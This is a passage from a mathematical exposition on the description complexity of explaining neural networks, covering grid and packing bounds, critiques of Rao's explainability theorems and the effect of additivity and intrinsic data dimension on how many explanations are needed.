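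Part of this increase reflects a weaker assumption, because a network with Euclidean constant $L$ can have a constant as large as $L\sqrt{d}$ in the largest-coordinate norm. For example, a network that outputs the average brightness of 784 pixels has constant 1 in the largest-coordinate norm and 1/28 in the Euclidean norm, and both formulas give $5^{784}$ cells. A network that outputs the brightness of a single pixel has constant 1 in both norms, so the Euclidean formula gives $140^{784}$ cells, while the largest-coordinate formula gives $5^{784}$. When both constants are known, the largest-coordinate one is the better choice because it never gives the higher count.

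Replacing the cubes with round cells would not remove the factor. By the same volume comparison, covering the whole cube takes at least $10^{1437}$ Euclidean balls of radius 0.1, because each has so little volume in 784 dimensions.

### Linear surrogates on the grid

Constant functions are crude surrogates. Rescaling the loan box to the unit square doubles the network's largest-coordinate constant from 0.22 to 0.44, so with $\varepsilon = 0.03$ the grid has eight cells per axis, or 64 in total. The letter's linear formula achieves the same error with a single cell.

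To see what linear surrogates save in general, put the tangent at the centre of each cell. Its error bound on a cube, $\beta d s^2/2$, stays within $\varepsilon$ if $s = \sqrt{2\varepsilon/(\beta d)}$, which gives a count of

$$\left\lceil \sqrt{\frac{\beta d}{8\varepsilon}}\, \right\rceil^d \approx \left(\frac{\beta d}{8\varepsilon}\right)^{d/2}.$$

The table compares the three grids at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, with $L$ or $\beta$ equal to 1.

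| Surrogate and assumption | d = 2 | d = 10 | d = 784 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constants, L = 1 in the largest-coordinate norm | 25 | 9.8 million | about 10^548 |
| Constants, L = 1 in the Euclidean norm | 64 | 1.1 trillion | about 10^1683 |
| Tangents, β = 1 in the Euclidean norm | 4 | 1.0 million | about 10^1180 |

For ten features, a grid of tangents needs about a millionth as many cells as a grid of constants under the same norm. Halving $\varepsilon$ multiplies the count by roughly $2^{d/2}$ instead of $2^d$, which for ten features is 32 instead of 1,024. But the count is still exponential in $d$, so the grid remains infeasible for 784 features. Using the best linear formula in each cell instead of the tangent would at most halve the error on the bowl-shaped function, which would reduce the count no more than doubling $\varepsilon$ would.

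Tangents need a smaller Euclidean grid than constants only if the network is smooth enough, with $\beta$ below $2L^2/\varepsilon$, which is 20 in the example. A ReLU network with kinks has no finite $\beta$, so the tangent count doesn't apply to it, but the counts for constants do.

More smoothness lowers the exponent further. Krieg and Ullrich (2026), in *Approximation of Functions*, survey how many function values an algorithm must query to recover an unknown function. If all partial derivatives up to order $s$ are at most 1 (here $s$ is not a half-width), the number of values needed has the form $(C_s d/\varepsilon)^{d/s}$, where $C_s$ depends only on $s$. This holds even for estimating just the function's average. For $s = 2$, the number has the same form as the tangent count.

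Infinitely smooth functions can still suffer from the curse of dimensionality, even though $d/s$ shrinks to zero as $s$ grows, because $C_s$ also changes with $s$. Krieg and Ullrich cite a 2009 theorem by Novak and Woźniakowski about functions whose partial derivatives of every order are at most 1. For any worst-case error below 1, an algorithm needs at least $2^{\lfloor d/2 \rfloor}$ function values, which is about $10^{118}$ for 784 features. The result depends on how the class is defined. Vybíral proved in 2014 that the curse disappears for another class of infinitely smooth functions, which limits a weighted sum of the derivatives of each order. These results are about the number of queries, not explanations, but the grid uses one query per constant, so they also limit how much a better choice of query points could help.

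### From cells to bits

The length of the description depends on both the number of cells and the number of digits used to write each cell's value. Rounding the values to finitely many digits introduces an error, which counts toward the same error tolerance $\varepsilon$.

For $L = 1$ in the largest-coordinate norm, $\varepsilon = 0.1$, and a network whose output lies between 0 and 1, using six cells per axis instead of five reduces the error within a cell to 1/12. That leaves 1/60 for rounding, so the values can be multiples of 1/30. There are 31 of these between 0 and 1, so five bits are enough to store each value. The order of the cells is fixed, so their boundaries need no further bits apart from a short header. The total is 180 bits for two features, about 300 million bits (38 megabytes) for ten, and about $10^{611}$ bits for 784. Splitting the allowed error evenly between cell width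 and rounding would require ten cells per axis and four bits per value, or 40 billion bits for ten features, because finer rounding adds only about one bit per cell, while more cells per axis multiply the number of cells in every dimension.

The values can also be compressed by going through the grid so that each cell is next to the one before it, and storing only the change in value. Neighbouring centres are 1/6 apart, so the value changes by at most five steps of 1/30. Only 11 changes are possible, so four bits are enough for each cell after the first. If $\varepsilon$ shrinks and the budget keeps the same proportions, the number of possible values grows but the number of possible changes stays at 11, so the bits per cell don't have to increase with the accuracy.

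This code also yields a finite list of functions such that every network satisfying the assumptions is within $\varepsilon$ of one on the list. The list is a cover of a set of functions, whereas the earlier cover was of a set of inputs. The logarithm of the size of the smallest such cover is called metric entropy or ε-entropy. *ε-entropy and ε-capacity of sets in function spaces* (Kolmogorov and Tikhomirov, 1959) is the classic work on it.

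### Rao's theorem

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, turns the grid into a theorem about explanations. Rao measures an explanation by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. Let $\kappa_f(\delta)$ be the smallest complexity of any explanation whose error is at most $\delta$. If $f$ has Lipschitz constant $L$ in the Euclidean norm on $[0,1]^d$, the theorem states that

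$$\kappa_f(\delta) = O\!\left(\left(\frac{L}{\delta}\right)^d \log\frac{L}{\delta}\right).$$

The $O$ means "at most some constant times this, once $\delta$ is small enough".

The proof uses the Euclidean grid with one constant per cell. It takes at least $L\sqrt{d}/2\delta$ cells per axis and assumes that each constant needs on the order of $\log(L/\delta)$ bits. Coding the changes between neighbouring cells, as above, would remove this logarithm. The proof drops the factor $(\sqrt{d}/2)^d$ in its last line, which is legitimate for a fixed number of features because the factor is then constant. But for 784 features this constant is $14^{784}$, or about $10^{899}$, so the formula does not show how networks with different numbers of features compare.

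A corollary in the same paper uses the formula for that purpose, concluding from the upper bound alone that for fixed $L$ and $\delta$, explanation complexity "grows exponentially with the dimension". With the missing factor restored, the bound grows faster than exponentially. More importantly, an upper bound can't show that the complexity itself grows.

Rao contrasts this with a single local explanation on a ball of radius $r$, for which another theorem gives only $O(\log(Lr/\delta))$ bits. For $r \le \delta/L$, one constant is enough, so a short description is plausible. For larger balls, the proof divides the ball into on the order of $(Lr/\delta)^d$ smaller ones and uses a program that looks up the constant for each. The bound includes the bits for $r$, $\delta$ and $L$, but not those for the constants, and the program would have to store the constants or contain the network. A local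 explanation therefore saves bits because its region is small, and for a large region it can be as long as a global one.

### Enough, but perhaps not needed

The grid works for every function with the given Lipschitz constant, so a particular network may need far fewer explanations. The network that outputs the brightness of one pixel has $L = 1$, so the grid gives it $10^{548}$ cells. Five slabs, each covering a fifth of that pixel's range, would be enough, and so would one linear formula. The tangent grid also overcounts on the loan box. At $\varepsilon = 0.03$ it uses four cells because $\beta$ allows for curvature in every direction, but the loan network curves only with income, so one formula is enough.

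The grid construction can overcount bits even more badly. Rao also proves that $\kappa_f(\delta)$ never exceeds the complexity of the network itself, since the network perfectly describes its own behaviour. An image network with a million 32-bit weights takes about 32 million bits plus a description of its architecture, so a bound of $10^{611}$ bits is true but useless. Nobody could read those weights, however, so a short description need not be readable.

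A short description does not limit the number of regions either. The 34-neuron sawtooth network can be described in a few thousand bits, but closely matching its 1,024 teeth with linear formulas on intervals takes more than a thousand formulas. To prove that some functions on the cube need exponentially many explanations, one has to use a packing argument to construct functions that no smaller collection can explain accurately.

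## Counting how many explanations are needed: the packing argument

A packing is a set of small regions that don't overlap. If a function can change in each region without affecting the others, each added region doubles the number of possible functions, and they soon outnumber the short explanations. The proof uses only the Lipschitz constant $L$, measured in the largest-coordinate norm unless stated otherwise.

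### One bump per cube

Pack the unit cube $[0,1]^d$ with smaller cubes of half-width $\varepsilon/L$. Each is $2\varepsilon/L$ wide, so the number that fit is

$$M = \left\lfloor \frac{L}{2\varepsilon} \right\rfloor^d.$$

In each cube, with centre $c$, we place the bump $b_c(z) = \max(0,\ \varepsilon - L\|z-c\|)$. This is a pyramid with height $\varepsilon$ at the centre that falls with slope $L$ to zero at the faces. We then give each bump a sign, $+1$ or $-1$, and add up the signed bumps. The $M$ independent choices of sign produce $2^M$ different functions.

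All of these functions have Lipschitz constant $L$. Two points in the same cube are on the same bump, which has slope $L$. If the points are in different cubes, the straight line between them leaves one cube and enters the other, and the function is zero at both crossings. The values at the two points therefore differ by at most $L$ times the combined length of the parts of the line inside those two cubes, which is no more than $L$ times the distance between the points. *Lipschitz widths* (2021) likewise proves that, in any norm, a sum of bumps on disjoint balls is no steeper than its steepest bump.

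Now take two different sign patterns, $f_1$ and $f_2$. At the centre $c$ of some cube, one function equals $\varepsilon$ and the other $-\varepsilon$. If the same explanation $g$ were within less than $\varepsilon$ of both functions everywhere, then

$$2\varepsilon = |f_1(c) - f_2(c)| \le |f_1(c) - g(c)| + |g(c) - f_2(c)| < 2\varepsilon,$$

which is impossible. So each of the $2^M$ functions needs an explanation of its own. Here an explanation means everything the reader receives about the whole cube, including all the regions and all the surrogates. There are only $2^M - 1$ binary strings shorter than $M$ bits, so in any language at least one function needs $M$ bits or more. Such functions are not rare exceptions, because fewer than one in a thousand of the $2^M$ functions have an explanation of $M - 11$ bits or less.

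### Comparison with the grid

When $L/2\varepsilon$ is a whole number, $M$ equals the number of cells in the grid of constants. The table compares the bits needed with the bits that the grid uses, for $L = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and outputs between 0 and 1. (Adding 0.5 to every bump function puts its values in that range.)

| Features | Bits needed for some function | Bits enough for every function |
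|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 180 |
| 10 | 9.8 million | 300 million |
| 784 | about 10^548 | about 10^611 |

The lower bound requires the error to be strictly below $\varepsilon$. If an error of exactly 0.1 is acceptable, the constant 0.5 explains all the bump functions. To cover that case, the bumps have to be slightly taller and therefore wider, so only four fit along each axis instead of five. The number of bits required still grows exponentially in $d$, but for ten features it drops to about a million.

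*Description Complexity Bounds for Analytic Approximations of Lipschitz Functions* (2026) proves lower and upper bounds of this kind, both of order $(L/\Delta)^d$ for error $\Delta$. The ratio between their constants is $2\cdot 160^d(4d^2+4d+7)$, or about $10^{25}$ for ten features. The paper does not optimise any of the constants. In the table, the ratio for ten features is only about 31.

The same paper points out that the lower bound also holds for a Euclidean Lipschitz constant, because a function with constant $L$ in the largest-coordinate norm has a Euclidean constant of at most $L$. But with many features, round bumps give a much stronger bound. We can choose centres in the unit cube that are at least 0.2 apart in Euclidean distance until no more fit. Balls of radius 0.1 around the centres don't overlap, so each can contain a bump of height 0.1. Balls of radius 0.2 around the same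 centres cover the cube, because any uncovered point could be another centre. For 784 features, covering the cube takes at least $10^{1201}$ such balls. Some function therefore needs at least $10^{1201}$ bits, while the Euclidean grid has about $10^{1683}$ cells.

Smoothness lowers the exponent but does not remove it. *Approximation bounds for norm constrained neural networks* (Jiao, Wang and Yang, 2022) uses smooth bumps whose height shrinks faster than their width. If the gradient must also be Lipschitz, $N^d$ bumps can have a height proportional to $1/N^2$, so the number of bits grows like $\varepsilon^{-d/2}$, as does the tangent grid's cell count.

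### How many boxes

Bits measure the total length of the explanations, not their number. To count explanations, we give neighbouring bumps opposite signs, in a chessboard pattern, and require every region to be a box, defined by one range per feature. A box that contains two centres also contains two neighbouring centres, where the function equals $\varepsilon$ and $-\varepsilon$. Any constant is off by at least $\varepsilon$ at one of them. With constant surrogates and an error below $\varepsilon$, each box can therefore contain only one centre, so the function needs at least $M$ boxes. The grid of constants uses no more boxes than necessary on this function.

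Allowing linear surrogates at most halves the number of boxes needed. Suppose a box contains three centres in a row, with values $\varepsilon$, $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. By the three-point argument used for the bowl, every linear formula is off by at least $\varepsilon$ at one of them. The same is true of four centres in a square. Any linear $g$ has the same sum over both diagonals, but the function's sums are $2\varepsilon$ and $-2\varepsilon$. The four absolute errors therefore total at least $4\varepsilon$, so at least one is $\varepsilon$ or more. A box on which a linear formula has error below $\varepsilon$ can therefore contain at most two centres, and ten features require at least 4.9 million boxes.

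But this function has a very short description, since the sign depends only on whether the sum of the cell's coordinates is even or odd. If regions could have any shape, two explanations would be enough, with the constant $\varepsilon/2$ on all the raised cells and $-\varepsilon/2$ on all the lowered ones. Two would also be enough for a random sign pattern, but specifying which cells belong to which region would then take about $M$ bits, so a count of explanations means little unless the regions are simple.

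### Bumps in a ReLU network

The bump functions would be irrelevant if no neural network could produce them, but a ReLU network can reproduce them exactly. Write $\sigma(t) = \max(0,t)$ for a ReLU unit. With one feature, Jiao and colleagues build the triangular bump from three units:

$$\sigma(1-|t|) = \sigma\big(1 - \sigma(t) - \sigma(-t)\big).$$

With $d$ features, computing a pyramid-shaped bump also requires finding the largest of the distances $|z_i - c_i|$. For non-negative $a$ and $b$, $\max(a,b) = \sigma(a) + \sigma(b-a)$, so two units can compare two distances, and repeating this in pairs finds the largest. The network then computes $\sigma(\varepsilon - L \cdot \text{largest distance})$. Each bump takes about $4d$ units. Only the output weight determines a bump's sign, so a single architecture can produce all $2^M$ functions by switching its output weights between $+1$ and $-1$.

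For ten features and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this construction uses about 390 million units. It proves that the bound applies to ReLU networks as a class, but not that ordinary training produces networks like this one. A single bump in one of 9.8 million cells would be hard to find by testing.

### Inside one region

A local explanation has to match the network only on its own region, but the packing argument also works there. Let the region be a cube of half-width $r$. The number of small cubes that fit inside is

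$$\left\lfloor \frac{Lr}{\varepsilon} \right\rfloor^d,$$

so some function with Lipschitz constant $L$ needs that many bits on this region alone. Halving $r$ divides the number by roughly $2^d$.

At $r = 2\varepsilon/L$, the region is twice as wide as a grid cell, and the bound is $2^d$ bits. A linear formula has $d+1$ coefficients, which take $32(d+1)$ bits if each is a 32-bit number. With eight features, the formula takes 288 bits, which is above the bound of 256, but with nine it takes 320, which is below the bound of 512. With nine or more features, there are therefore too few such formulas to cover all the sign patterns.

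This count understates how easily linear surrogates fail. They already fail with two features, because the region then holds four bumps and no linear formula can fit the chessboard pattern. The loan network had $L = 0.22$, so with $\varepsilon = 0.03$ the region would extend about 2,700 euros and 2.7 percentage points either side of the applicant. Another network, no steeper, could differ from every linear formula by at least 0.03 somewhere in that small box. The letter's formula works over a much larger box because the loan network is almost linear, which $L$ doesn't measure.

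The bit count matters for richer surrogates. A decision tree with four leaves can represent the chessboard pattern on two features. But with 20 features, the same small region contains $2^{20}$ bumps, and for most sign patterns a tree, a rule list or even another neural network would need about a million bits to represent the pattern.

### If the average error is enough

Changing the sign of one bump hardly affects the average error, so an argument about average error needs functions that differ in many cubes. Jiao and colleagues prove that for $M \ge 8$ there are at least $2^{M/4}$ sign patterns, any two of which differ in more than an eighth of the cubes. The average height of a pyramid in $d$ dimensions is $\varepsilon/(d+1)$. If the cubes fill the whole space, any two of these functions therefore differ on average by more than

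$$\frac{1}{8}\cdot\frac{2\varepsilon}{d+1} = \frac{\varepsilon}{4(d+1)}.$$

No explanation can be within half that distance of both functions, so for some function, an explanation with average error below $\varepsilon/(8(d+1))$ needs at least $M/4$ bits. With ten features and bumps of height 0.1, keeping the average error below 0.0011 can take 2.4 million bits.

An average error of $\delta$ requires about $(L/16(d+1)\delta)^d$ bits. *Transformers as Measure-Theoretic Associative Memory* (2026) uses a bound of the same form, $(c/d\varepsilon)^d$, which holds only for errors up to $c/d$. Likewise, for 784 features and $L = 1$, the packing argument gives no bound once the permitted average error exceeds about 0.00008, because not even one bump would fit.

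This is more than a weakness of the proof. *Entropy and Learning of Lipschitz Functions under Log-Concave Measures* (2025) approximates Lipschitz functions in high dimensions by low-degree polynomials, measuring average error under log-concave distributions, which include the normal distribution. For a fixed degree, the number of coefficients grows as a power of $d$ rather than exponentially. A quadratic polynomial in 784 features has 308,505 coefficients, which is too many to read but far fewer than $10^{548}$.

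### Testing Rao's lower bounds

In the paper that turned the grid into an upper bound on explanation complexity, Rao also states a lower bound. Let $f$ have Lipschitz constant $L$ on $[0,1]^d$. According to the theorem, any explanation that a program of at most $k$ bits can compute has a worst-case error of at least a constant times

$$L \cdot 2^{-k/d}.$$

This can't hold for every such $f$, because a constant function satisfies the Lipschitz condition for any $L$ and a very short program reproduces it exactly. The statement also conflicts with Rao's own result that the complexity needed never exceeds that of $f$.

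The proof contains two mistakes. First, it assumes that a program of $k$ bits can divide the cube into at most $2^{k+1}$ regions with different constant values. But $2^{k+1}$ limits the number of programs, not the number of values that one program can output. For example, a short program that returns the first feature can output infinitely many values. Second, the proof shows that $f$ varies by at most $LD$ within a region of diameter $D$, but then uses $LD$ as a lower bound on that variation.

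Even if the theorem were true, it would not support Rao's conclusion that the exponential dependence on dimension is intrinsic. Solving the formula for $k$ gives roughly $d\log_2(L/\delta)$ bits for an error of $\delta$, which grows only linearly in $d$. With $L/\delta = 10$, that is 33 bits for ten features and about 2,600 for 784.

Packing supplies a correct replacement. Programs of at most $k$ bits can compute at most $2^{k+1}-1$ explanations. Choose enough bumps to make $M \ge k+1$, and at least one sign pattern is left without a good explanation. For every $k$ there is therefore some function with Lipschitz constant $L$ on which every such program has a worst-case error of at least

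$$\frac{L}{2\left\lceil (k+1)^{1/d} \right\rceil}.$$

With ten features and a million bits, the corrected bound is $L/8$, while Rao's formula gives $L \cdot 2^{-100{,}000}$, up to a constant. The corrected bound is much stronger, but it applies to the hardest function in the class, not to any particular network.

Rao's bound of $O(\log(Lr/\delta))$ bits for a local explanation on a ball of radius $r$ leaves out the bits for the function's values, and the packing argument shows that the bound itself is false. With one feature, the ball is an interval, and some function needs $\lfloor Lr/\delta \rfloor$ bits to get the error below $\delta$. For $L = 1$, $r = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.001$, that is 500 bits, while $\log_2 500$ is about 9. The ratio grows without limit as $\delta$ shrinks, so no fixed constant in the $O$ can make the bound hold. With $d$ features, filling the ball with centres as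 above shows that some function needs at least $(Lr/2\delta)^d$ bits. If the constant could depend on $f$, the theorem would be true but uninformative, because the constant could include the bits needed to describe the whole network.

The claim still holds for balls small enough that a single constant is an accurate explanation. Suppose $L = 1$, $\delta = 0.1$ and $r = 0.05$, with outputs between 0 and 1. Within the ball, the network's output differs from its value at the center by at most 0.05. That leaves 0.05 for rounding, so the constant can be a multiple of 0.1. There are 11 such multiples, so four bits are enough for any number of features. The stated formula is wrong even here, because this case requires $r \le \delta/L$, which makes $\log(Lr/\delta)$ zero or negative. The number of bits depends instead on the range of outputs divided by $\delta$.

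Rao also has a theorem about average error, for random functions of $n$ yes/no features with a yes/no output. Rao's calculation shows that, with high probability, every explanation of up to about $0.18 \cdot 2^n$ bits is wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs. For 20 features, that is 189,000 bits. The theorem as stated puts the limit at about $2^n - n$ bits, which is too high. An explanation could store the outputs for 60% of the inputs and give the more common answer for the rest, which would take about $0.6 \cdot 2^n$ bits and be wrong on at most 20% of inputs. LIME and SHAP use yes/no features, so the corrected version is still a useful warning about functions without any pattern.

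### When the match has to be exact

Some impossibility results concern explanations with no error. Rao's complexity gap theorem states that if the Kolmogorov complexity $K$ of an explanation $g$ is lower than that of the network $f$ by more than a fixed constant, $K(g) < K(f) - c$, then $f$ and $g$ differ on at least one input. The proof is that if $g$ matched $f$ everywhere, the shortest program for $g$ would also compute $f$, so $K(f)$ could not be larger than $K(g)$.

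The theorem assumes only that $f$ is computable, but it doesn't show where the explanation differs from $f$ or by how much. Rao derives a minimum error from it, equal to the smallest possible distance between two different outputs. For a classifier, that means at least one wrong decision. For a score that can take any real value, the minimum is zero because there is no smallest distance. Suppose someone rounds a network's weights from 32 bits to 16, and no shorter description of the original exists. The rounded network must then differ from the original somewhere, but perhaps only in the sixth decimal place of the score. We also generally can't check the theorem's condition for a given network, because $K(f)$ is uncomputable.

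Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove a result about systems with random outputs, such as language models. It states that four things can't all hold together: a complex environment, good performance, an interpretable explanation and complete faithfulness. They define each one as follows:

- The environment's complexity is the average of $C(y\mid x)$, the length of the shortest program that produces the correct output $y$ from the input $x$.
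- Performance is the average of $-\log_2 Q(y\mid x)$, where $Q$ is the probability that the system gives to the correct output. Lower is better.
- An interpretable explanation has to be short. Shortness isn't sufficient, but it is necessary, and an impossibility proof needs no more than that.
- An explanation is completely faithful if a fixed program can compute the system's output probabilities from it to any precision.

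If $\ell$ is the length in bits of a completely faithful explanation of the system's behaviour at $x$, then

$$-\log_2 Q(y\mid x) + \ell + 2\log_2(\ell+1) \ \ge\ C(y\mid x) - \text{constant}.$$

The constant depends on the programming language and on the program that interprets explanations, but not on the system, $x$ or $y$. Suzuki and Wang prove the inequality by constructing a program that produces $y$ from $x$. It uses the explanation to compute the probabilities, then identifies $y$ from about $-\log_2 Q(y\mid x)$ further bits, using a standard code. The total length of the explanation and these bits therefore can't be much less than $C(y\mid x)$. The logarithmic term accounts for the bits that mark where the explanation ends. Suppose the correct reply to a prompt has complexity 1,000 bits and the system gives it probability $2^{-200}$. Ignoring the constant, a completely faithful explanation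 must then be at least about 780 bits long.

The inequality places no meaningful constraint on explanations of the loan network. The network's output is a short number or a yes/no decision, so $C(y\mid x)$ is tiny, and the explanation "0.42" is completely faithful at a single input where the network outputs 0.42. The inequality matters for systems that produce long texts or images.

The bound also depends on measuring the complexity of each output separately. Suzuki and Wang point out that if entropy, the average unpredictability of the output, replaced $C(y\mid x)$, the inequality would place no limit on the explanation, because the performance term alone is always at least as large as the entropy. Their example is an environment that always returns the same long, patternless string. The output's entropy is zero, and a system can predict the string perfectly, but a faithful explanation has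 to contain the whole string.

From this they conclude that AI governance should assume explanations are always incomplete. That is reasonable if the goal is an exact account of a language model. But they prove nothing about explanations that are allowed a small error, which they leave to future work. The packing argument does allow for error, but it describes only the worst function that $L$ permits.

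### The ceiling set by the network

A network's parameters and architecture specify it exactly, so a network with $W$ parameters of $b$ bits each never needs a description longer than $Wb$ bits plus the bits for its architecture. For a million 32-bit parameters, $Wb$ is $3.2 \times 10^7$ bits. At $L = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the packing bound is $5^{10} \approx 9.8$ million bits for ten features and $5^{11} \approx 48.8$ million for eleven. With eleven features, this architecture has fewer possible parameter settings than there are sign patterns, so it can't produce them all. With ten, it has more settings than patterns, but that doesn't prove it can produce every pattern.

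Larger networks raise the limit only slightly. Suzuki and Wang give 56 billion bits for a model with seven billion 8-bit parameters, and the packing bound exceeds that at 16 features. For 784 features, a function that needs $10^{548}$ bits could not be stored anywhere. The exponential bound applies to the functions the Lipschitz constant allows, but for real networks the growth has to stop at $Wb$ bits.

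Suzuki and Wang cite a reading speed of 238 words a minute, at 4.6 characters per word. At seven bits per character, someone would need about 70 hours without a break to read the million parameters and would understand nothing from them.

The size of the weights also limits what a network can approximate. For each layer, Jiao and colleagues take the largest sum of absolute weights (including the bias) entering any one neuron, and raise it to 1 if it is smaller, except in the output layer. They multiply these numbers together to get a product $P$. The number of bits needed to tell networks with a given $P$ and depth apart, to within a root-mean-square error of $\varepsilon$ on a grid of points, is at most about $P^2 \times \text{depth}/\varepsilon^2$. This bound doesn't depend on the width and grows at most logarithmically with the number of features. Telling the bump functions apart takes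 a number of bits that grows exponentially with the number of features, so networks with a fixed $P$ and depth can't approximate them all.

Their explicit bound implies that, for ten features, three hidden layers and $P = 10$, some function with $L = 1$ differs from every such network by at least 0.023, however wide the network is. But $P$ is a product of factors from each layer. If each of the four layers of weights contributes a factor of 10, then $P = 10{,}000$ and the guaranteed difference falls to 0.004. A lender could calculate $P$ from the weights, without sampling any applicants. *Approximation bounds for norm constrained deep neural networks* (Maiale, Trofimova and De Marinis, 2025) extends the theory to many activation functions other than ReLU.

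## Replacing worst-case assumptions by the structure of real networks and data

The figure of $10^{548}$ explanations for an MNIST-sized input comes from assuming only that the network has $L = 1$. Real networks often have more structure, and real images fill only a tiny part of the cube. The table shows how three kinds of structure change the number of constants needed, with $L = 1$ in the largest-coordinate norm, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $d = 784$.

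| Assumption | Number of constants | With these numbers |
|---|---|---|
| None | $\lceil L/2\varepsilon\rceil^d$ | about 10^548 |
| The output depends on only 10 features | $\lceil L/2\varepsilon\rceil^{10}$ | 9.8 million |
| The features' effects add up | $d\,\lceil L/2\varepsilon\rceil$ | 3,920 |
| The data have intrinsic dimension 13 | about $C\,(L/2\varepsilon)^{13}$ | C × 1.2 billion |

The factor $C$ depends on the shape of the data. The guarantee in the last row holds only on the data, while those in the other rows hold on the whole cube.

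### Networks that use few features

If the output depends on only $m$ features, the grid has to divide only those $m$ axes, as with the one-pixel network and its five slabs. With five intervals per axis, three relevant features need $5^3 = 125$ cells, regardless of how many features the network receives. The explanation must also include a list of the relevant features, but specifying 10 out of 784 takes only 75 bits.

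Trained networks seldom ignore a feature completely. Suppose setting all features except the $m$ relevant ones to the middle of their ranges changes the output by at most $\eta$. An explanation that uses only the relevant features then has up to $\eta$ of extra error, so the count becomes $\lceil L/(2(\varepsilon-\eta))\rceil^m$. With $\eta = 0.02$ and $m = 10$, the count rises from 9.8 million to 282 million.

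Each of the 774 ignored pixels can move by half its range, so if they all have the same slope and push the output in the same direction, that slope can't exceed about 0.00005 if $\eta$ is to stay that low. A network may therefore have ten dominant features and still not be close to a ten-feature function in the worst case.

### Additive networks

An additive network has the form

$$f(z) = c + f_1(z_1) + f_2(z_2) + \dots + f_d(z_d).$$

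Engineers can build an additive network by giving each feature its own small subnetwork and summing the outputs. A one-dimensional grid then explains each subnetwork's function $f_j$, and about $d$ such grids replace the single $d$-dimensional one.

If the grid for $f_j$ is off by at most $\varepsilon_j$, the whole explanation is off by at most $\varepsilon_1 + \dots + \varepsilon_d$. Some input reaches this total, because the features vary independently and every grid can have its largest error in the same direction at once. The slopes also add up, so $L = L_1 + \dots + L_d$ in the largest-coordinate norm. If each feature gets a share of the tolerance proportional to its slope, $\varepsilon_j = \varepsilon L_j/L$, then every feature needs $\lceil L/2\varepsilon\rceil$ cells. With 5 cells for each of 784 features, the explanation has $5 \times 784 = 3{,}920$ constants.

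If $L = 1$ holds only in the Euclidean norm, the slopes can add up to $\sqrt{784} = 28$. Each feature then needs 140 cells, for a total of 109,760, compared with $10^{1683}$ without additivity. If every $f_j$ has slope 1 by itself, then $L = 784$ and the total is about 3.1 million.

The typical error is far below the worst case. Suppose each $f_j$ is linear with slope 1/784 and the features are independent and evenly spread. The individual errors then mostly cancel, and the root-mean-square error is about 0.002 instead of 0.1. Neighbouring pixels in real images are correlated, so their errors would cancel less.

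The loan network is additive because it is the sum of a curve in income and a line in debt ratio. At $\varepsilon = 0.03$, the grid of constants needed 64 squares, but two one-dimensional grids need only 16 constants. The packing argument doesn't apply because an additive function can't have an isolated bump. Additivity also makes formal proofs easier, since a verifier can examine each component $f_j$ separately. Simple function classes can also make explanations more informative.

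Additivity rules out interactions, such as a debt ratio that matters more at low incomes. Letting pairs of features interact requires up to 306,936 two-dimensional grids. If the pairs' Lipschitz constants sum to 1, each grid has 25 cells, for a total of up to 7.7 million. The exponent in the cell count is now the number of features that interact at once.

### Data that fill little of the cube

The box-counting dimension measures how a set of inputs fills space. Let $N(s)$ be the smallest number of boxes of width $s$ that cover the set. Its dimension is

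$$k = \lim_{s\to 0}\frac{\log N(s)}{\log(1/s)}.$$

Halving $s$ doubles the number of boxes for a line, so $k = 1$, and quadruples it for a surface, so $k = 2$. An explainer that must be accurate only on this set needs one constant per occupied box. At the grid's cell width of $2\varepsilon/L$, that is $N(2\varepsilon/L)$ constants, or roughly $C(L/2\varepsilon)^k$.

The factor $C$ can be large. *Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold* (Stanczuk, Deveney and colleagues, 2022) uses a "spaghetti line" as a test case, the curve $(\sin t, \sin 2t, \dots, \sin 100t)$. After rescaling to the unit cube, one full period of the curve needs about 1,500 boxes rather than the five that its dimension of 1 suggests, because the fastest coordinates cross a box whenever $t$ grows by about 0.004.

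Rao proves that if the data have box-counting dimension $k$, an explanation with average error at most $\delta$ on them needs only $O((1/\delta)^k \log(1/\delta))$ bits. The $O$ omits a factor of $(L\sqrt d)^k$, which is about $10^{19}$ for $k = 13$, $L = 1$ and $d = 784$ pixels.

Rao states the theorem for any network, but the proof works only for Lipschitz ones. It replaces any other $f$ with a Lipschitz approximation and then treats $L$ as a constant. But a closer approximation to a jump must be steeper, so $L$ grows as $\delta$ shrinks. The proof also assumes that the boxes' positions take few bits to describe. Naming a cell directly in a 784-dimensional grid with six cells per axis takes about 2,000 bits, while its value takes five.

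### Estimates of k for images

Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, estimated $k$ from distances between images. In $k$ dimensions, the number of neighbours within distance $r$ grows like $r^k$, so in high dimensions the nearest neighbours are all almost equally far away. If $T_j$ is the distance from $x$ to its $j$-th nearest neighbour, the estimate from $n$ neighbours is

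$$\hat k(x) = \left[\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j=1}^{n-1}\log\frac{T_n}{T_j}\right]^{-1}.$$

Pope and colleagues combined these values over many images by averaging their inverses. Their ranges in the table come from using 3 to 20 neighbours. Stanczuk and colleagues instead used a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images. Very close to the data, the model's corrections point straight back towards the data, so the directions with almost no correction are those in which the data vary.

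| Data | Method | Estimated k | Constants, if C = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Neighbour distances | 7–13 | 78,000 to 1.2 billion |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | Neighbour distances | 13–26 | 10^9 to 10^18 |
| ImageNet (large photographs) | Neighbour distances | 26–43 | 10^18 to 10^30 |
| MNIST, by digit | Diffusion model | 66–152 | 10^46 to 10^106 |

The two MNIST estimates differ by a factor of at least five, and the resulting counts differ by dozens of orders of magnitude. Stanczuk and colleagues tested both methods on artificial images of known dimension. For 100-dimensional images, the diffusion method gave estimates of 98 and 100, while the neighbour-distance method gave 34 to 40. For 10-dimensional images, the neighbour-distance method was much closer, at 8.2 to 8.9. Pope and colleagues had validated that method on generated images with at most 10 dimensions, where this underestimation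 is small.

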